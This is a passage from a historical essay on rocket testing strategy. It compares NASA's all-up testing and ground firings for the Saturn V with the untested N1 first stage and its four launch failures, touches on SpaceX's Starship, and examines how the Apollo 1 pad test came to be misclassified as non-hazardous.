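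Von Braun replied on 8 November, four days after the lunch. He saw "no fundamental reason" not to fly all-up on the first flight, but he wanted NASA to keep a fallback plan in case a stage ran into trouble. He told Mueller by telephone that his team was solidly behind the idea, which Bilstein considers an exaggeration. Mueller recalled that von Braun called the plan risky but agreed to support it. Kurt Debus, who ran the launch center in Florida, was more enthusiastic, because he had seen rockets blow up at every phase of flight.

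### The ground tests that remained

All-up testing changed what NASA flew, but engineers still tested the rocket's parts and stages on the ground. These tests mattered more than before because there would be fewer flights in which to find a mistake.

They first tested single parts under somewhat harsher conditions than they expected in flight. According to von Braun, they gave each part a reliability figure, such as 0.9999998, and multiplied the figures together to get the reliability of the whole rocket, which had to stay above 0.99. If every part had a reliability of 0.9999998, a rocket could have about 50,000 parts and still meet that target.

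Figures like these deserve some caution. Demonstrating a reliability of 0.9999998 by testing alone would take about 15 million trials without a failure, so the engineers must have relied heavily on analysis. Multiplying the figures also assumes that the parts fail independently, as does the arithmetic for the N1's engines.

Integrated tests were the best check on that assumption. Huntsville built a simulator that could run all the major subsystems of the three stages together. It had replicas of the propellant tanks, which engineers could fill, empty and pressurize, and it reproduced the electrical network that linked the rocket to its ground equipment. On a separate electronic simulator, engineers could simulate a high-altitude wind or the shutdown of one of the second stage's five engines and see how the guidance system responded, without risking flight hardware.

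The stages went through long checks before anyone fired them. Workers filled the first stage's tanks with water at 105 percent of the greatest pressure expected in flight, adding dye so that television cameras would show any leak. The finished stage then spent ten weeks in a test cell. Bilstein reports that checks of individual stages on the first three Saturn Vs found 40 serious defects that the launch site's own procedures would have missed.

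The next step was static firing. The table lists the main firings of complete first and second stages before the first flight, based on NASA's *55 Years Ago*, NASA's *First Test Firing of Saturn V First Stage*, Apollo Explorer and Bilstein.

| Date | Stage | Length or result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 1965 | First stage | 6.5 seconds |
| 9 August 1965 | Second stage | Full duration |
| 23 April 1966 | Second stage, test copy | 15 seconds |
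| 20 May 1966 | Second stage, test copy (fourth test) | 354.5 seconds, full duration |
| 25 May 1966 | Second stage, test copy | Ended early because of two fires |
| 15 November 1966 | First stage | Last firing in Huntsville |
| 1 and 30 December 1966 | Second stage of the first flight rocket | Six minutes on 30 December |
| 3 March 1967 | First stage, test copy | 15 seconds, then two more firings within three weeks |
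| 16 May 1967 | First stage of the fourth rocket | Successful acceptance firing |

Together these sources account for at least 14 firings, but the real number was higher because Huntsville also fired the first stages of the first three rockets. The longest second-stage firings ran about six minutes, as long as the stage had to work in flight.

NASA test-fired the stages it was going to fly as well as the test copies, so it could also catch a bad weld or a badly fitted valve in a particular stage. Soviet engineers did neither for the N1's first stage.

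Once the stages reached Florida, crews tested them together. American Spacecraft counts 456 tests in the catalog for the first Saturn V, most of them on single systems. In one series of ten, engineers simulated faults in the last seconds before liftoff to see whether the rocket would shut down safely. In another test, they released the rocket's hold-down arms and disconnected its cables, as in a real launch, but with the engines off.

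### What the second stage revealed

The S-II, the Saturn V's second stage, is the best example of why these tests were worth keeping. North American Aviation built it in California, with very thin tank walls to save weight. Its insulation kept falling off during tests, and its welds caused problems for years.

In October 1964 the first finished lower tank dome burst during a water pressure test, before it reached the required pressure. Investigators traced the failure to a hand-welded repair around a small plate. Engineers then redesigned the dome so that the plate was part of the dome's metal and needed no weld.

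On 29 September 1965 a complete S-II structure broke apart at 144 percent of the highest load expected in flight, while engineers were simulating the end of the first stage's burn. This was much less worrying than the burst dome, because the engineers had deliberately pushed the structure beyond its limits and learned how much margin it had. The main drawback was that they lost a stage they still needed.

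They lost another stage on 28 May 1966, eight days after its successful full-duration firing. Technicians in Mississippi who were looking for the cause of the recent fires filled the hydrogen tank with helium to check its pressure. They did not know that an earlier crew had disconnected the pressure sensors and relief switches. The tank burst and injured five people. Rees had warned in a confidential memo the previous December that an explosion might destroy this stage and damage the only test stand.

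The accident reflected how the crews ran the test more than the stage's design. But investigators found tiny cracks near the break, and inspectors then found more in other stages. Repairs delayed the first flight rocket's second stage, which reached Florida in January 1967, four months after the first stage. Until it arrived, crews assembled the rocket with a hollow spacer in its place.

The delays continued after it arrived. In May 1967 inspectors found hairline cracks in the welds of another S-II at the factory. NASA's managers ordered crews to take the assembled rocket apart, x-ray the flight stage and check it with dye. The crews found and repaired a dozen flaws. These had probably been there when the stage passed its six-minute firing, so passing even a full-length firing did not prove that a stage was sound.

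NASA could have flown the first stage with a dummy second stage while North American fixed the real one, the S-II. That flight would have provided early evidence about the F-1 engines but none about the S-II, which was causing the most trouble.

### Which tests NASA dropped

NASA dropped the flights with dummy upper stages and the crewed flights of the Saturn I. It kept the firings of single engines and complete stages, the structural tests, the simulators and the launch rehearsals. In a 1968 letter to government auditors, a senior NASA official cited the emphasis on ground tests instead of flight tests as one reason the agency needed fewer launches than it had expected.

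NASA did cut some ground tests, for reasons that had little to do with Mueller's memo. By the spring of 1965 the S-II was so late that von Braun proposed reworking its test program, and Samuel Phillips, who directed Apollo, agreed. NASA canceled the copy of the stage meant for vibration tests of the complete rocket and decided to use the structural test copy instead. It also sent another copy straight to Mississippi, skipping tests planned in California. These changes saved $17 million and some time but left less spare hardware. When the structural copy broke apart that September, engineers planned to use the Mississippi copy for the vibration tests, but it burst the following May.

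One kind of step-by-step flight testing continued. The Saturn V's third stage and its ring of guidance equipment flew first on a smaller rocket, the Saturn IB, from February 1966. The third stage used the same type of engine as the second stage, the S-II. By the time the Saturn V was ready, only its first two stages had never flown, and only the first stage's engine, the F-1, had no flight experience.

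The biggest cut was in uncrewed flights of the complete rocket. Von Braun had expected at least ten and Mueller's official schedule had six, but NASA flew two. The second had serious engine problems. According to NASA, Phillips still recommended in April 1968 that the third carry a crew, because he believed engineers understood the causes and could fix the problems in time.

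## Can test flights replace ground firings? The N1 and Saturn V records

Like the first Saturn V, the first N1 flew as an all-up test, with live upper stages and a spacecraft that was supposed to orbit the Moon. But NASA fired complete first stages on the ground before flying them, and Soviet engineers could not do the same because Korolev had turned down the test stand they needed. The two flight records are therefore a test of whether flights can make up for missing ground firings, though a rough one, because the N1 also had six times as many first-stage engines and they were less mature.

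### February 1969: the engines stop at 69 seconds

When the first N1 launched on 21 February 1969, electrical interference made its engine-monitoring system, KORD, shut down a healthy engine and the engine paired with it at liftoff. A fire then damaged KORD's cables, and at 69 seconds KORD shut down the other 28 engines. Chertok writes in NASA's edition of his memoirs that the damaged cables picked up 25 volts of interference, but KORD could tolerate only 15. The false signal also reached the KORD units on the second and third stages.

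Many of the project's leaders took the loss well. The rocket had left the pad and steered for a minute, and engineers had measured its loads and vibration in flight. Mishin, the chief designer, reportedly called the failure a random accident, according to RussianSpaceWeb.

A ground firing would very probably have revealed the same problems. The interference came from the explosive charges that opened the engine valves, so KORD would have stopped engine 12 on a test stand too. The two thin tubes that fed the fire broke within 25 seconds of liftoff, under vibration that the engines would also have produced on the ground.

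Chertok's team separated the cables, wrapped the engines in asbestos and protected KORD's power circuits. They also stopped KORD from shutting down engines in response to pressure pulsations, although Kuznetsov's engine bureau objected. That change prevented a repeat of the false alarm, but it left KORD unable to act on one of its four warning signs.

### July 1969: an explosion on the pad

On 29 May the N1's managers rehearsed what they would tell the state commission about the next launch. Chertok said his team could not predict what KORD would do if a fire damaged its cables again. Viktor Litvinov, a ministry official, advised him not to mention this to the commission.

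Vladimir Barmin, who was responsible for the launch site, pointed out that the first rocket could have lost its engines 50 seconds earlier, close to the pad. He proposed blocking every engine shutdown for the first 15 to 20 seconds so that even a failing rocket would fly clear. After an argument, Barmin agreed not to raise the idea with the commission, and Chertok and two colleagues promised to study it. They did not have time to add the block to the second rocket.

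That rocket lifted off late on 3 July. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Largest explosion in space history rocks Tyuratam*, the oxygen pump of engine 8 exploded 0.22 seconds before liftoff and tore off part of the skirt around the engines. The rocket still climbed to about 200 meters. Between 10.5 and 12 seconds, every engine except number 18 shut down, and that engine's thrust tipped the rocket over. The escape system pulled the empty crew capsule away at 15 seconds. At 23 seconds the rocket fell on its side onto the pad with most of its propellant still on board.

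About 85 percent of the propellant did not detonate, which kept the blast to roughly 5 tons instead of a possible 400. The explosion still knocked down a 180-meter lightning tower and threw a 400-kilogram gas tank onto the roof of the assembly building, four kilometers away. Nobody was hurt, because the range had evacuated the area. The second pad, three kilometers away, was almost undamaged, but repairs to the first took until 1972.

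Barmin's block might not have saved the pad. The explosion had cut pipes to the neighboring engines and started a fire. KORD shut down at least four engines because their readings were out of limits, but the recordings did not show what stopped most of the others. If those other engines had run out of propellant or burned, blocking the shutdown command would not have kept them running.

Everyone accepted that the failure began in engine 8, but they disagreed about why, and tests did not settle the question. Kuznetsov's engineers believed that a loose object, perhaps a steel diaphragm from a sensor, had entered the pump. Ivan Raykov, an engine specialist in Mishin's bureau, suspected that the pump's rotor had shifted slightly and scraped its housing, which in liquid oxygen would cause an explosion.

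Kuznetsov's side had a strong interest in the loose-object explanation. If the pumps could explode on their own, the flights would have to stop. Both Kuznetsov and Mishin had also approved the engines. Valentin Glushko, a rival engine designer, told the party's defense industry secretary, Dmitriy Ustinov, that he did not believe in an evil spirit throwing things into pumps. But engineers preparing for the third launch did find debris in four of the first-stage engines, including a piece about 25 millimeters across.

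A firing of this stage would have exposed the fault, because the pump exploded before the rocket left the ground. But the N1's engines could be fired only once, so engineers could only have tested a different stage, with 30 other engines. If 2 percent of the pumps were liable to explode, one firing would have had about a 45 percent chance of including a bad pump. Two firings, using up 60 engines, would have raised the chance to about 70 percent.

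### The military asks for ground tests

After the second N1 failure, Marshal Nikolay Krylov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wrote to the minister in charge of the program that its testing method was wrong. The method came from missile development, which typically used up 20 to 60 test rockets before a missile became reliable. The N1 was too large and expensive to test that way. Krylov wanted engines and stages that engineers could fire on the ground and then fly without taking them apart.

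Chertok and Mikhail Melnikov, another of Mishin's deputies, agreed with the whole letter. They proposed developing reusable engines, building a test stand for the first stage and assembling each new rocket only after its stages had passed their firings. Sergey Okhapkin, Mishin's first deputy, preferred specific repairs, including filters in front of the pumps, wider gaps between the pumps' moving parts, fire suppression and a 50-second block on engine shutdown.

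The repairs would take at least a year, and reusable engines would not be ready before 1972. Chertok later thought the two failures should have been enough to stop the flights, but neither he nor anyone above him proposed stopping them at the time.

### June 1971: the rocket rolls

Before the third N1 lifted off on 27 June 1971, workers also added protection against stray electrical signals. All 30 first-stage engines ran normally, but half a second after liftoff the rocket began to roll around its long axis. The small nozzles that controlled roll turned as far as they could but were too weak to stop it.

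According to Chertok, the roll passed 8 degrees at 14 seconds and reached 60 degrees at 50 seconds. RussianSpaceWeb's *Third time is not charm for the N1* also gives 145 degrees at 14.5 seconds, so the measurements or their interpretation must have differed. Air pressure began to break the rocket apart at 47.8 seconds. The block on engine shutdown ended at 50 seconds, and all 30 engines stopped at once.

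The block worked as Barmin had wanted. The first two stages fell about 20 kilometers from the pad. Chertok estimates that without the block, the rocket would have come down a kilometer away and destroyed the pad.

Investigators concluded that the exhaust from the 30 engines had combined into a swirling flow that twisted the rocket. The twisting force was several times greater than the control system could resist. It was probably weaker on the first flight because two engines had shut down. Computer models based on the flight measurements supported this explanation, and a 1/50-scale wind-tunnel model later produced a similar force. Engineers studied the effect for years, but according to RussianSpaceWeb, the matter was never fully resolved.

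This failure is the best argument for flight testing in the Soviet record. A test stand would have held the stage still, and its walls and flame channels would have changed the flow of exhaust. Engineers might still have noticed the twisting force if they had measured the load on each hold-down arm, but they would have needed a reason to look for it. A scale model was a cheaper way to find the problem on the ground.

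### November 1972: seven seconds short

The fourth N1 was nearly a new rocket, with four small steering engines to control roll, digital flight computers and a new fire-suppression system. The earlier flights were harder to use as evidence because each repair also added parts that had never flown.

In May 1972 Chertok climbed inside the N1's first stage and wondered which engine might contain a hidden defect. He could have found out only by firing the stage, or at least each engine. He compared flying without such a test to crossing a minefield without a mine detector. In September he took over technical leadership of the launch from Mishin, who was in the hospital. Gleb Tabakov, a deputy minister responsible for engines, told Chertok he had advised the minister to wait for the reusable engines.

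The rocket lifted off on 23 November 1972 and flew normally for longer than any N1 before it. Its six central engines shut down as planned at 94.5 seconds to reduce the load on the structure. At about 107 seconds, seven seconds before the first stage would have finished burning, an explosion tore through the engine compartment.

Engineers worked out where the explosion began from the order in which sensors stopped sending data. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Failed swan song of the Soviet Moon rocket*, data from engine 4 stopped first, followed by engine 3 after 0.004 seconds and engine 20 after 0.016 seconds. Data from engine 22, on the opposite side of the rocket and about 14 meters away, stopped 0.030 seconds after data from engine 4.

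Kuznetsov argued that engine 4 was damaged in the failure but did not cause it. He thought the abrupt shutdown of the six central engines had sent a pressure shock through the propellant pipes, which broke and started a fire. He wanted investigators to finish examining the wreckage before reaching a conclusion. Dmitriy Kozlov, who headed production of the rocket, replied that the structure was strong enough to survive such a shock.

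In July 1973 the state commission decided that the oxygen pump in engine 4 had burned through, perhaps because of a faulty bearing or shaft. Kuznetsov walked out of the meeting and apparently never signed the finding. A specialist from the aviation industry's main engine institute also disagreed. The commission rejected Kuznetsov's theory, but it still called for a gentler engine shutdown and for welded pipe joints on the next rocket, both of which would have made sense if he was right.

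More evidence supports the pump explanation, since the earliest disturbances came from around engine 4. Either fault could have appeared in a full-length firing, which would have run the pumps past 107 seconds and included the shutdown of the six central engines. But if only engine 4's pump was defective, firing another stage might not have revealed the defect.

### What a stand would probably have found

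The table sets out the four failures. Its last column is a judgment, since nobody ever fired the stage on the ground.

| Launch | How the flight ended | Cause found | Would a first-stage firing have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | KORD stopped the last 28 engines at 69 seconds | Electrical interference, broken tubes and fire | Very probably |
| 3 July 1969 | Fell on the pad at 23 seconds | Explosion in the oxygen pump of engine 8; trigger disputed | Certainly in that stage; about an even chance in another |
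| 27 June 1971 | Broke up from 48 seconds; engines stopped at 50 | Twisting force from the combined exhaust | Probably not |
| 23 November 1972 | Exploded at about 107 seconds | Failure of the oxygen pump in engine 4; disputed by Kuznetsov | Quite possibly |

Chertok's claim that the missing stand doomed the rocket fits the first launch best and does not fit the third. The claim is plausible for the second and fourth, although firing every engine before flight would have been a more direct way to find bad pumps.

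The flights were also a slow way to learn. Each one ended at the first fatal fault, so it revealed little about what would have failed next. The second stage never fired in flight. The launches were four months, two years and 17 months apart, partly because the second one destroyed a pad. A plan from March 1970 called for seven more test flights before the first lunar landing, but the program flew only two.

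### Why spare engines did not save the rocket

In theory, the N1 should have survived most engine failures. Suppose each of its 30 first-stage engines had a 2 percent chance of failing. The figure comes loosely from Chertok's estimate of two propulsion failures per 100 missile launches. It is only a rough guide to a single engine because some of those missiles had several.

If the engines fail independently, the chance that none fails is 0.98³⁰, or about 54.5 percent. The chance that exactly one fails is 30 × 0.02 × 0.98²⁹. For exactly two, there are 435 possible pairs, so the chance is 435 × 0.02² × 0.98²⁸. KORD shuts down the engine opposite each failed one, and the rocket can fly with four engines off.

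| Engines that fail | Chance | Engines off, counting partners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5% | 0 | Flight continues |
| 1 | 33.4% | 2 | Flight continues |
| 2 | 9.9% | Up to 4 | Flight continues |
| 3 or more | 2.2% | Usually 6 or more | Rocket usually lost |

At least one engine would therefore fail in about 45 percent of launches, but the rocket would be lost in only about 2 percent. The figure is slightly below 2.2 percent because two of three failed engines may already be opposite each other. The chance of four losses in a row would be less than one in four million.

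All four N1s were lost, so something in this calculation was badly wrong, though probably not the 2 percent engine failure rate. The four rockets had 120 first-stage engines in total, and according to the official findings, two of them (1.7 percent) exploded on their own. The sample is small, but it suggests that the engines failed about as often as the specialists had feared.

The mistake was to assume that each failure would stay in one engine. On the first flight, a fire caused the same false signal to reach every engine still running. On the second and fourth, an exploding pump damaged neighboring engines. KORD took four or five hundredths of a second to stop an engine, but the explosion on the fourth flight affected engines on both sides of the rocket within three hundredths. On the third flight, no engine failed, and the trouble came from the engines' combined exhaust.

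Once a single engine failure can destroy the stage, extra engines add risk instead of protection. If each of 30 engines has a 2 percent chance of exploding, the chance of losing the rocket rises from about 2 percent to 45 percent. With five engines, as on the Saturn V's first stage, it would be about 10 percent.

Even a few successful firings of the complete stage would not have proved the N1 safe. Engineers would also have needed to cause some failures deliberately, for example by cutting a cable or stopping one engine while the others ran.

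### What two Saturn V flights revealed

The first Saturn V flew on 9 November 1967, carrying the uncrewed Apollo 4 spacecraft. All three stages worked, and the third restarted in orbit, as it would have to on the way to the Moon. This was a striking success for Mueller's method, but one flight is weak evidence of reliability, because a rocket that failed half the time would still have had an even chance of passing.

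Apollo 6, on 4 April 1968, went much less well. About two minutes after liftoff, the rocket shook lengthwise roughly five times a second for about half a minute. Engineers call this pogo, after the pogo stick. Small changes in thrust make the rocket stretch and shorten, which disturbs the flow of propellant to the engines and changes their thrust again. The shaking was strong enough to make NASA worry about the safety of a crew.

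Then two of the second stage's five engines shut down. A thin pipe carrying hydrogen to the igniter had broken in one engine. The command to stop that engine also stopped a healthy one, because workers had crossed the wires to the two engines' oxygen valves. This was a common-cause failure much like the one that doomed the first N1. In both cases, a fault in one place shut down a sound engine elsewhere. The Saturn V survived because its guidance system kept it steady and the remaining engines burned longer. Later the third stage failed to restart, probably because its igniter pipe had broken too.

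Critics of all-up testing could fairly point to Apollo 6. It had several serious problems at once, which Huntsville's one-change-at-a-time rule was meant to prevent. Mueller's supporters could reply that a flight with dummy upper stages would not have revealed the engine failures.

The ground firings had not caught these problems either. A test stand holds a stage still and cannot reproduce how the whole rocket stretches in flight, so it is poorly suited to finding pogo. A firing also could not easily expose the crossed wires if all five engines shut down together at the end. Testing each shutdown command separately would have found them and would have been much cheaper than a flight.

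The igniter pipes had a subtler problem. Their flexible sections vibrated as hydrogen rushed through them. On the ground, the intense cold turned the surrounding air to liquid, which damped the vibration, but the second stage fired at an altitude with almost no air. Engineers had tested the pipes many times, but only in air. When they ran them in a vacuum chamber, the flexible sections broke.

By then about ten engines of this type had flown on earlier Saturn rockets without the fault stopping any of the engines. A few more step-by-step flights might therefore not have revealed it either.

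Engineers replaced the flexible sections with solid pipe. To control pogo, they put pockets of helium in the first stage's oxygen lines, where the gas cushioned pressure changes. They checked this change with analysis and ground firings. The flight had shown them what to look for, and ground tests let them repeat the igniter failure and try the repairs without using up another rocket.

This is why NASA could put a crew on the next Saturn V. Apollo 8 launched on 21 December 1968 and carried three astronauts into lunar orbit. Phillips, who directed Apollo, had argued since April that engineers understood the problems and could fix them in time. NASA relied much more on that understanding than on the number of flights. Two successful flights would have ruled out only an extremely unreliable rocket. Even ten in a row, the number Huntsville had wanted, would have shown with 95 percent confidence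 only that the rocket worked at least 74 percent of the time.

The same limit applies to the Saturn V's full flight record. Its 13 flights used 65 F-1 engines, and none of the engines failed in flight. But if each engine had had a 2 percent chance of failing, there would still have been a 27 percent chance of no failures. The long record of ground firings is better evidence that the F-1 was reliable.

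NASA did not get rid of pogo completely either. On Apollo 13, in April 1970, violent shaking made the second stage's center engine shut down about two minutes early. The other four engines burned for longer, and the rocket reached orbit. The oxygen tank explosion that later ended the mission was a separate incident.

### Starship and learning by flying

SpaceX, the American rocket company, is the modern example of learning from flights. Its Starship is larger than the N1 or the Saturn V and has 33 first-stage engines, three more than the N1. The company expects to lose early vehicles and builds new ones quickly, so it can use the results of each flight to change the next design.

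But SpaceX also fired Starship's engines on the ground, so its test flights did not replace ground firing. On 9 February 2023, before the first flight, SpaceX held down a complete first stage and tried to fire all 33 engines together. The team turned one engine off beforehand and another stopped by itself, so 31 ran, for several seconds and at about half thrust.

The first flight, on 20 April 2023, showed how much this shortened test had left out. Three engines were not running properly at liftoff, and others failed on the way up. SpaceX later reported that leaking propellant had caused fires at the base of the rocket, which cut the connection between the main flight computer and most of the engines. The first N1 had failed in much the same way. The exhaust also broke up the concrete under the pad. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, noted that the engines had fired at only half thrust in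 the ground test. The rocket tumbled and broke apart about four minutes after liftoff.

SpaceX recovered much faster than the N1 program. It installed a water-cooled steel plate under the pad, improved the fire suppression and flew again that November, when all 33 engines ran throughout the climb. It also fired engine clusters on the ground before later flights. Of the eleven flights up to October 2025, only the first failed to reach stage separation.

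The upper stage had a less even record. It came down under control in the ocean on five of those eleven flights. SpaceX lost an upper stage during the climb in both January and March 2025, and another went out of control in space that May. In June, one exploded on a test stand before an engine firing. The next two flights, in August and October, went largely as planned. None of the eleven flights carried a crew.

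This supports learning by flying under conditions the N1 lacked. SpaceX flew eleven times in 30 months, while the N1 flew four times in 45. SpaceX could fire an engine on the ground before flying it, and could also fire the whole cluster. Its first flight badly damaged the pad, but the pad was not out of use for years. These advantages make a lost rocket more useful as a test, because engineers can fix the fault and soon see whether the repair works, but they do not make it acceptable to lose a crew.

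### New engines and the end of the N1

The next N1, number 8L, was due to have the reusable engines that Krylov and others had asked for, so each one could be test-fired before flight. If this had cut each engine's chance of exploding from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the chance of at least one explosion among 30 engines would have fallen from 45 percent to about 6 percent. But the program still had no stand for firing the complete first stage, so how the engines affected one another could have been tested only in flight.

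The 8L rocket never flew. In early May 1974 Ustinov called leading officials together to decide the N1's future, but he did not invite Mishin or Kuznetsov. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *USSR kills its Moon rocket*, officials no longer believed that Kuznetsov's bureau could make 30 engines work reliably flight after flight. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, said that no scientific project justified the N1. Yuriy Mozzhorin, whose institute had forecast the first launch's chances, reportedly argued for flying 8L because the new engines made success much more likely, though he could not guarantee it.

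Ustinov had already made up his mind. A government decree of 21 May 1974 replaced Mishin with Glushko, who had told Chertok that nobody could build anything with "rotten" engines. Glushko ended work on the N1 within weeks. When he asked Boris Dorofeyev, the rocket's chief designer, to write the cancellation order, Dorofeyev refused, so Glushko wrote it himself. By then the program had cost an estimated four billion rubles. In 1976 workers took apart two complete rockets and the parts for several more.

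Some of the reusable engines survived in storage, and an American company later bought and modified them for the Antares rocket, which used two at a time. On the rocket's fifth flight, in October 2014, one engine exploded about 15 seconds after liftoff. NASA's investigators traced the explosion to the oxygen pump but could not tell whether a weak design, a manufacturing defect or debris had caused it. The engine was more than 40 years old and had passed a ground firing before the flight.

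## Apollo 1: an integrated test that killed its crew

Engineers test on the ground partly because they expect a failure there to do less harm than one in flight, but Apollo's worst accident happened during a ground test. On 27 January 1967 Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee died in a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had not shortened the rehearsal, and the rocket beneath them had no fuel on board.

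The fullest account is NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board*, which uses the mission's original number. Six of the board's eight members came from NASA, one from the Air Force and one from the Bureau of Mines. Members of Congress objected that the board had no members from outside the government, but it still severely criticized both NASA and North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft.

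### What the test was for

In the plugs-out test, crews would run all the rocket and spacecraft systems as close to flight condition as possible, go through a shortened countdown and then simulate the flight. At the simulated liftoff, they would disconnect the cables and hoses linking the spacecraft to the ground. Unlike tests of single parts, this would show whether the rocket and spacecraft worked together without outside support, and whether breaking the connections caused electrical interference.

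In September 1966 the astronauts asked to practice an emergency escape at the end of the test. They wanted to do this in a test that everyone considered safe, because the later rehearsal, the countdown demonstration, would use a fully fueled rocket and NASA had classified it as hazardous.

On 31 October NASA and North American decided to run the test with the flight crew on board, the hatch closed and the cabin full of pure oxygen. A panel of investigators later called this a significant change in test philosophy, according to Apollo Explorer's *The Apollo Spacecraft*, a NASA chronology. But engineers had almost three months to add the change to the written procedure, and the panel found no sign that it came too late for them to do so.

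### Why the cabin was so dangerous

American spacecraft flew with pure oxygen at about 5 pounds per square inch (psi), roughly a third of the air pressure at sea level. That gave astronauts enough oxygen to breathe and required simpler equipment than a mixture of gases. On the launch pad, however, the cabin pressure had to be above the outside pressure of 14.7 psi to keep air from leaking in and to help seal the hatch, so the crews filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 psi.

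Air is about 21 percent oxygen, which contributes about 3.1 psi of the pressure at sea level. The cabin on the pad therefore held more than five times as much oxygen as an ordinary room of the same size, and more than three times as much as it would have held in orbit.

Investigators counted 2,528 materials in the spacecraft that might catch fire, including nylon nets that kept small objects from falling into the equipment, Velcro strips and plastic foam. NASA required each material to pass a spark test and to burn no faster than 1.27 centimeters a second in oxygen at 5 psi. The netting and one type of Velcro passed. But NASA had set the limit on burning speed for the cabin atmosphere in orbit, and at 16.5 psi these materials burned about twice as fast. North American used a looser standard with no limit on burning speed, and NASA had not written its stricter rule into the contract.

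Preparations for the test put still more flammable material on board. Workers had laid two foam pads over the couch struts to protect the wiring during the escape practice. Apollo Explorer also lists paper checklists, nylon window covers and polyethylene bags, none of which would have flown. No flammability rule covered items carried only for a test.

The inner hatch opened inward, so cabin pressure held it shut. The crew could not open it if cabin pressure was more than about 0.25 psi above the pressure outside. The difference was already 2 psi before the fire began, so they would have had to vent the cabin first. Investigators put the shortest time for an unaided escape at 60 seconds. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the Review Board, told Congress it took about 90 seconds to open the hatch and get out.

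### The afternoon of 27 January

The astronauts entered the spacecraft at 1:00 p.m. Grissom noticed a sour smell in his oxygen supply, and the test team stopped the countdown for more than an hour to take a sample. Investigators later found that the smell was unrelated to the fire. At 2:45 workers installed the hatch and began filling the cabin with oxygen.

The radio links then had problems for hours. Grissom's microphone would not switch off, and at times the control room could not understand the crew. People in three different places looked for the fault, with nobody in charge of the search. At 6:20 the team stopped the countdown ten minutes before the simulated liftoff, and they never reached the step that gave the test its name.

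The table gives the main events in local time, as NASA reconstructed them. The times after 6:31:22 are estimates, because the spacecraft had stopped sending data.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:30:55 | Brief disturbance in the spacecraft's electrical power |
| 6:31:05 | First report of fire from the crew |
| 6:31:12 | Fire becomes intense |
| 6:31:17 | Last voice transmission begins |
| 6:31:19 | Cabin bursts at 29 psi or more |
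| 6:31:22 | Voice and data stop |
| 6:31:30 | Atmosphere in the cabin is lethal |
| About 6:32 | Workers begin trying to remove the hatches |
| About 6:36 | All three hatches are open |
| Shortly before 6:40 | Firefighters reach the spacecraft |
| About 6:45 | Doctors arrive |

About 25 seconds after the first report, nobody could have survived in the cabin. The flames climbed the nets on the left side and spread across the ceiling, dropping burning nylon. The fire probably kept Grissom from reaching the valve that released cabin pressure, but the valve was so small that opening it would have delayed the rupture by less than a second. White apparently stayed strapped in his couch, as the emergency plan required, and tried to open the hatch.

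When the cabin burst, flames shot out onto the work platform. Workers ran, afraid that the spacecraft would explode or that the fire would ignite the escape rocket above it. Several came back with fire extinguishers. Their gas masks were made for toxic fumes and did not work in thick smoke, so five men took turns at the hatches, working by touch until they had to leave to breathe. Doctors treated 27 men for the effects of the smoke.

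The board never identified what started the fire, but it judged an electrical arc most likely, near the floor on Grissom's side, where power cables ran close to the equipment that controlled the cabin air. The Teflon insulation on the wires resisted fire well but wore through easily. Investigators found many examples of badly installed wiring, and someone had left a wrench socket in the spacecraft. The fire had destroyed the most suspect cable and the metal edge that might have rubbed against it.

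Engineers then built a full-scale copy of the cabin, filled it with the same kinds of materials and started a fire with a hot wire. The pressure rose much as it had in the accident, which supported the board's account of how the fire spread. In tests with pure oxygen at 5 psi, the fire was slower and much less severe. The experiment was a kind of integrated test, because it burned the materials together in their proper places. A similar test in 1966 could have revealed the danger with nobody inside. The board recommended such tests for future spacecraft and warned that burning small samples in a laboratory could be misleading.

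### A test that nobody had classified as hazardous

The board called the test conditions "extremely hazardous" and found that the organizations responsible for planning, running and safeguarding the test had failed to recognize this. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a NASA history, reports that the safety office at the Kennedy Space Center, the launch site in Florida, considered this the key finding.

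NASA routinely classified a test as hazardous if it involved a fueled vehicle, propellants that ignite on contact, extremely cold liquids, high-pressure tanks, live explosive devices or an altitude chamber. The Apollo 1 test met none of these criteria because it involved an unfueled rocket with three astronauts sealed in pure oxygen. Such a list protects people only from dangers that someone has already thought of. The same problem applies to AI tests that could cause harm.

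The Apollo 1 test kept the non-hazardous classification that safety staff had given the plugs-out procedure for an earlier spacecraft, number 009, which flew without a crew. Safety staff would review the procedure again only if engineers changed it in a way that made it hazardous. Adding a crew, a closed hatch and pure oxygen did make it hazardous, but the people who made these changes did not recognize the hazard, so they never sent the new procedure to the safety office.

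Borman explained in the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Investigation into Apollo 204 Accident* (1967) that North American was responsible for identifying hazardous tests, but that NASA also had the authority and the duty to catch the mistake. The panel on test procedures compared Apollo with other programs and reported, in an appendix to NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board*, that the Titan rocket program had a safer arrangement, in which safety staff reviewed every procedure.

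If the test had been classified as hazardous, the space center's safety office and the Air Force would have reviewed it, and the Air Force was supposed to have at least 30 days to do so. Engineers would also have had to write emergency procedures, and fire and ambulance crews would have stood by. Borman said a rescue team with breathing equipment and a fire-resistant vehicle was on duty for hazardous tests. On 27 January the team was due only for the escape practice at the end of the test, and it was on its way to the pad when the fire broke out.

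It is doubtful that these precautions would have saved the crew. Even in ideal conditions, workers needed at least 70 seconds to remove the three hatches from outside, and the cabin became lethal in 25 seconds. But doctors thought resuscitation might have been possible for up to four minutes after the astronauts lost consciousness. The workers on the pad, who had no suitable masks or training for such a fire, took about five minutes to open the hatches. A trained team waiting beside the spacecraft might have reached the crew in time to revive them, though the astronauts would already have inhaled toxic gas and suffered burns.

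The review might have done more good than the rescue team. A safety engineer who had to approve the test would have had a reason to ask what could burn in the cabin and how the crew would get out. The safety staff were also used to pure oxygen, so they might still have missed the danger. But if someone had noticed it, NASA could have removed the extra foam and paper, filled the cabin with air or run the test without a crew.

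### Signs of hurry

Senator William Fulbright blamed the fire on the "inflexible, but meaningless" goal of landing an American on the Moon by 1970. The New York Times made a similar argument. The spacecraft's history contains evidence of schedule pressure, but little of it links that pressure directly to the fire.

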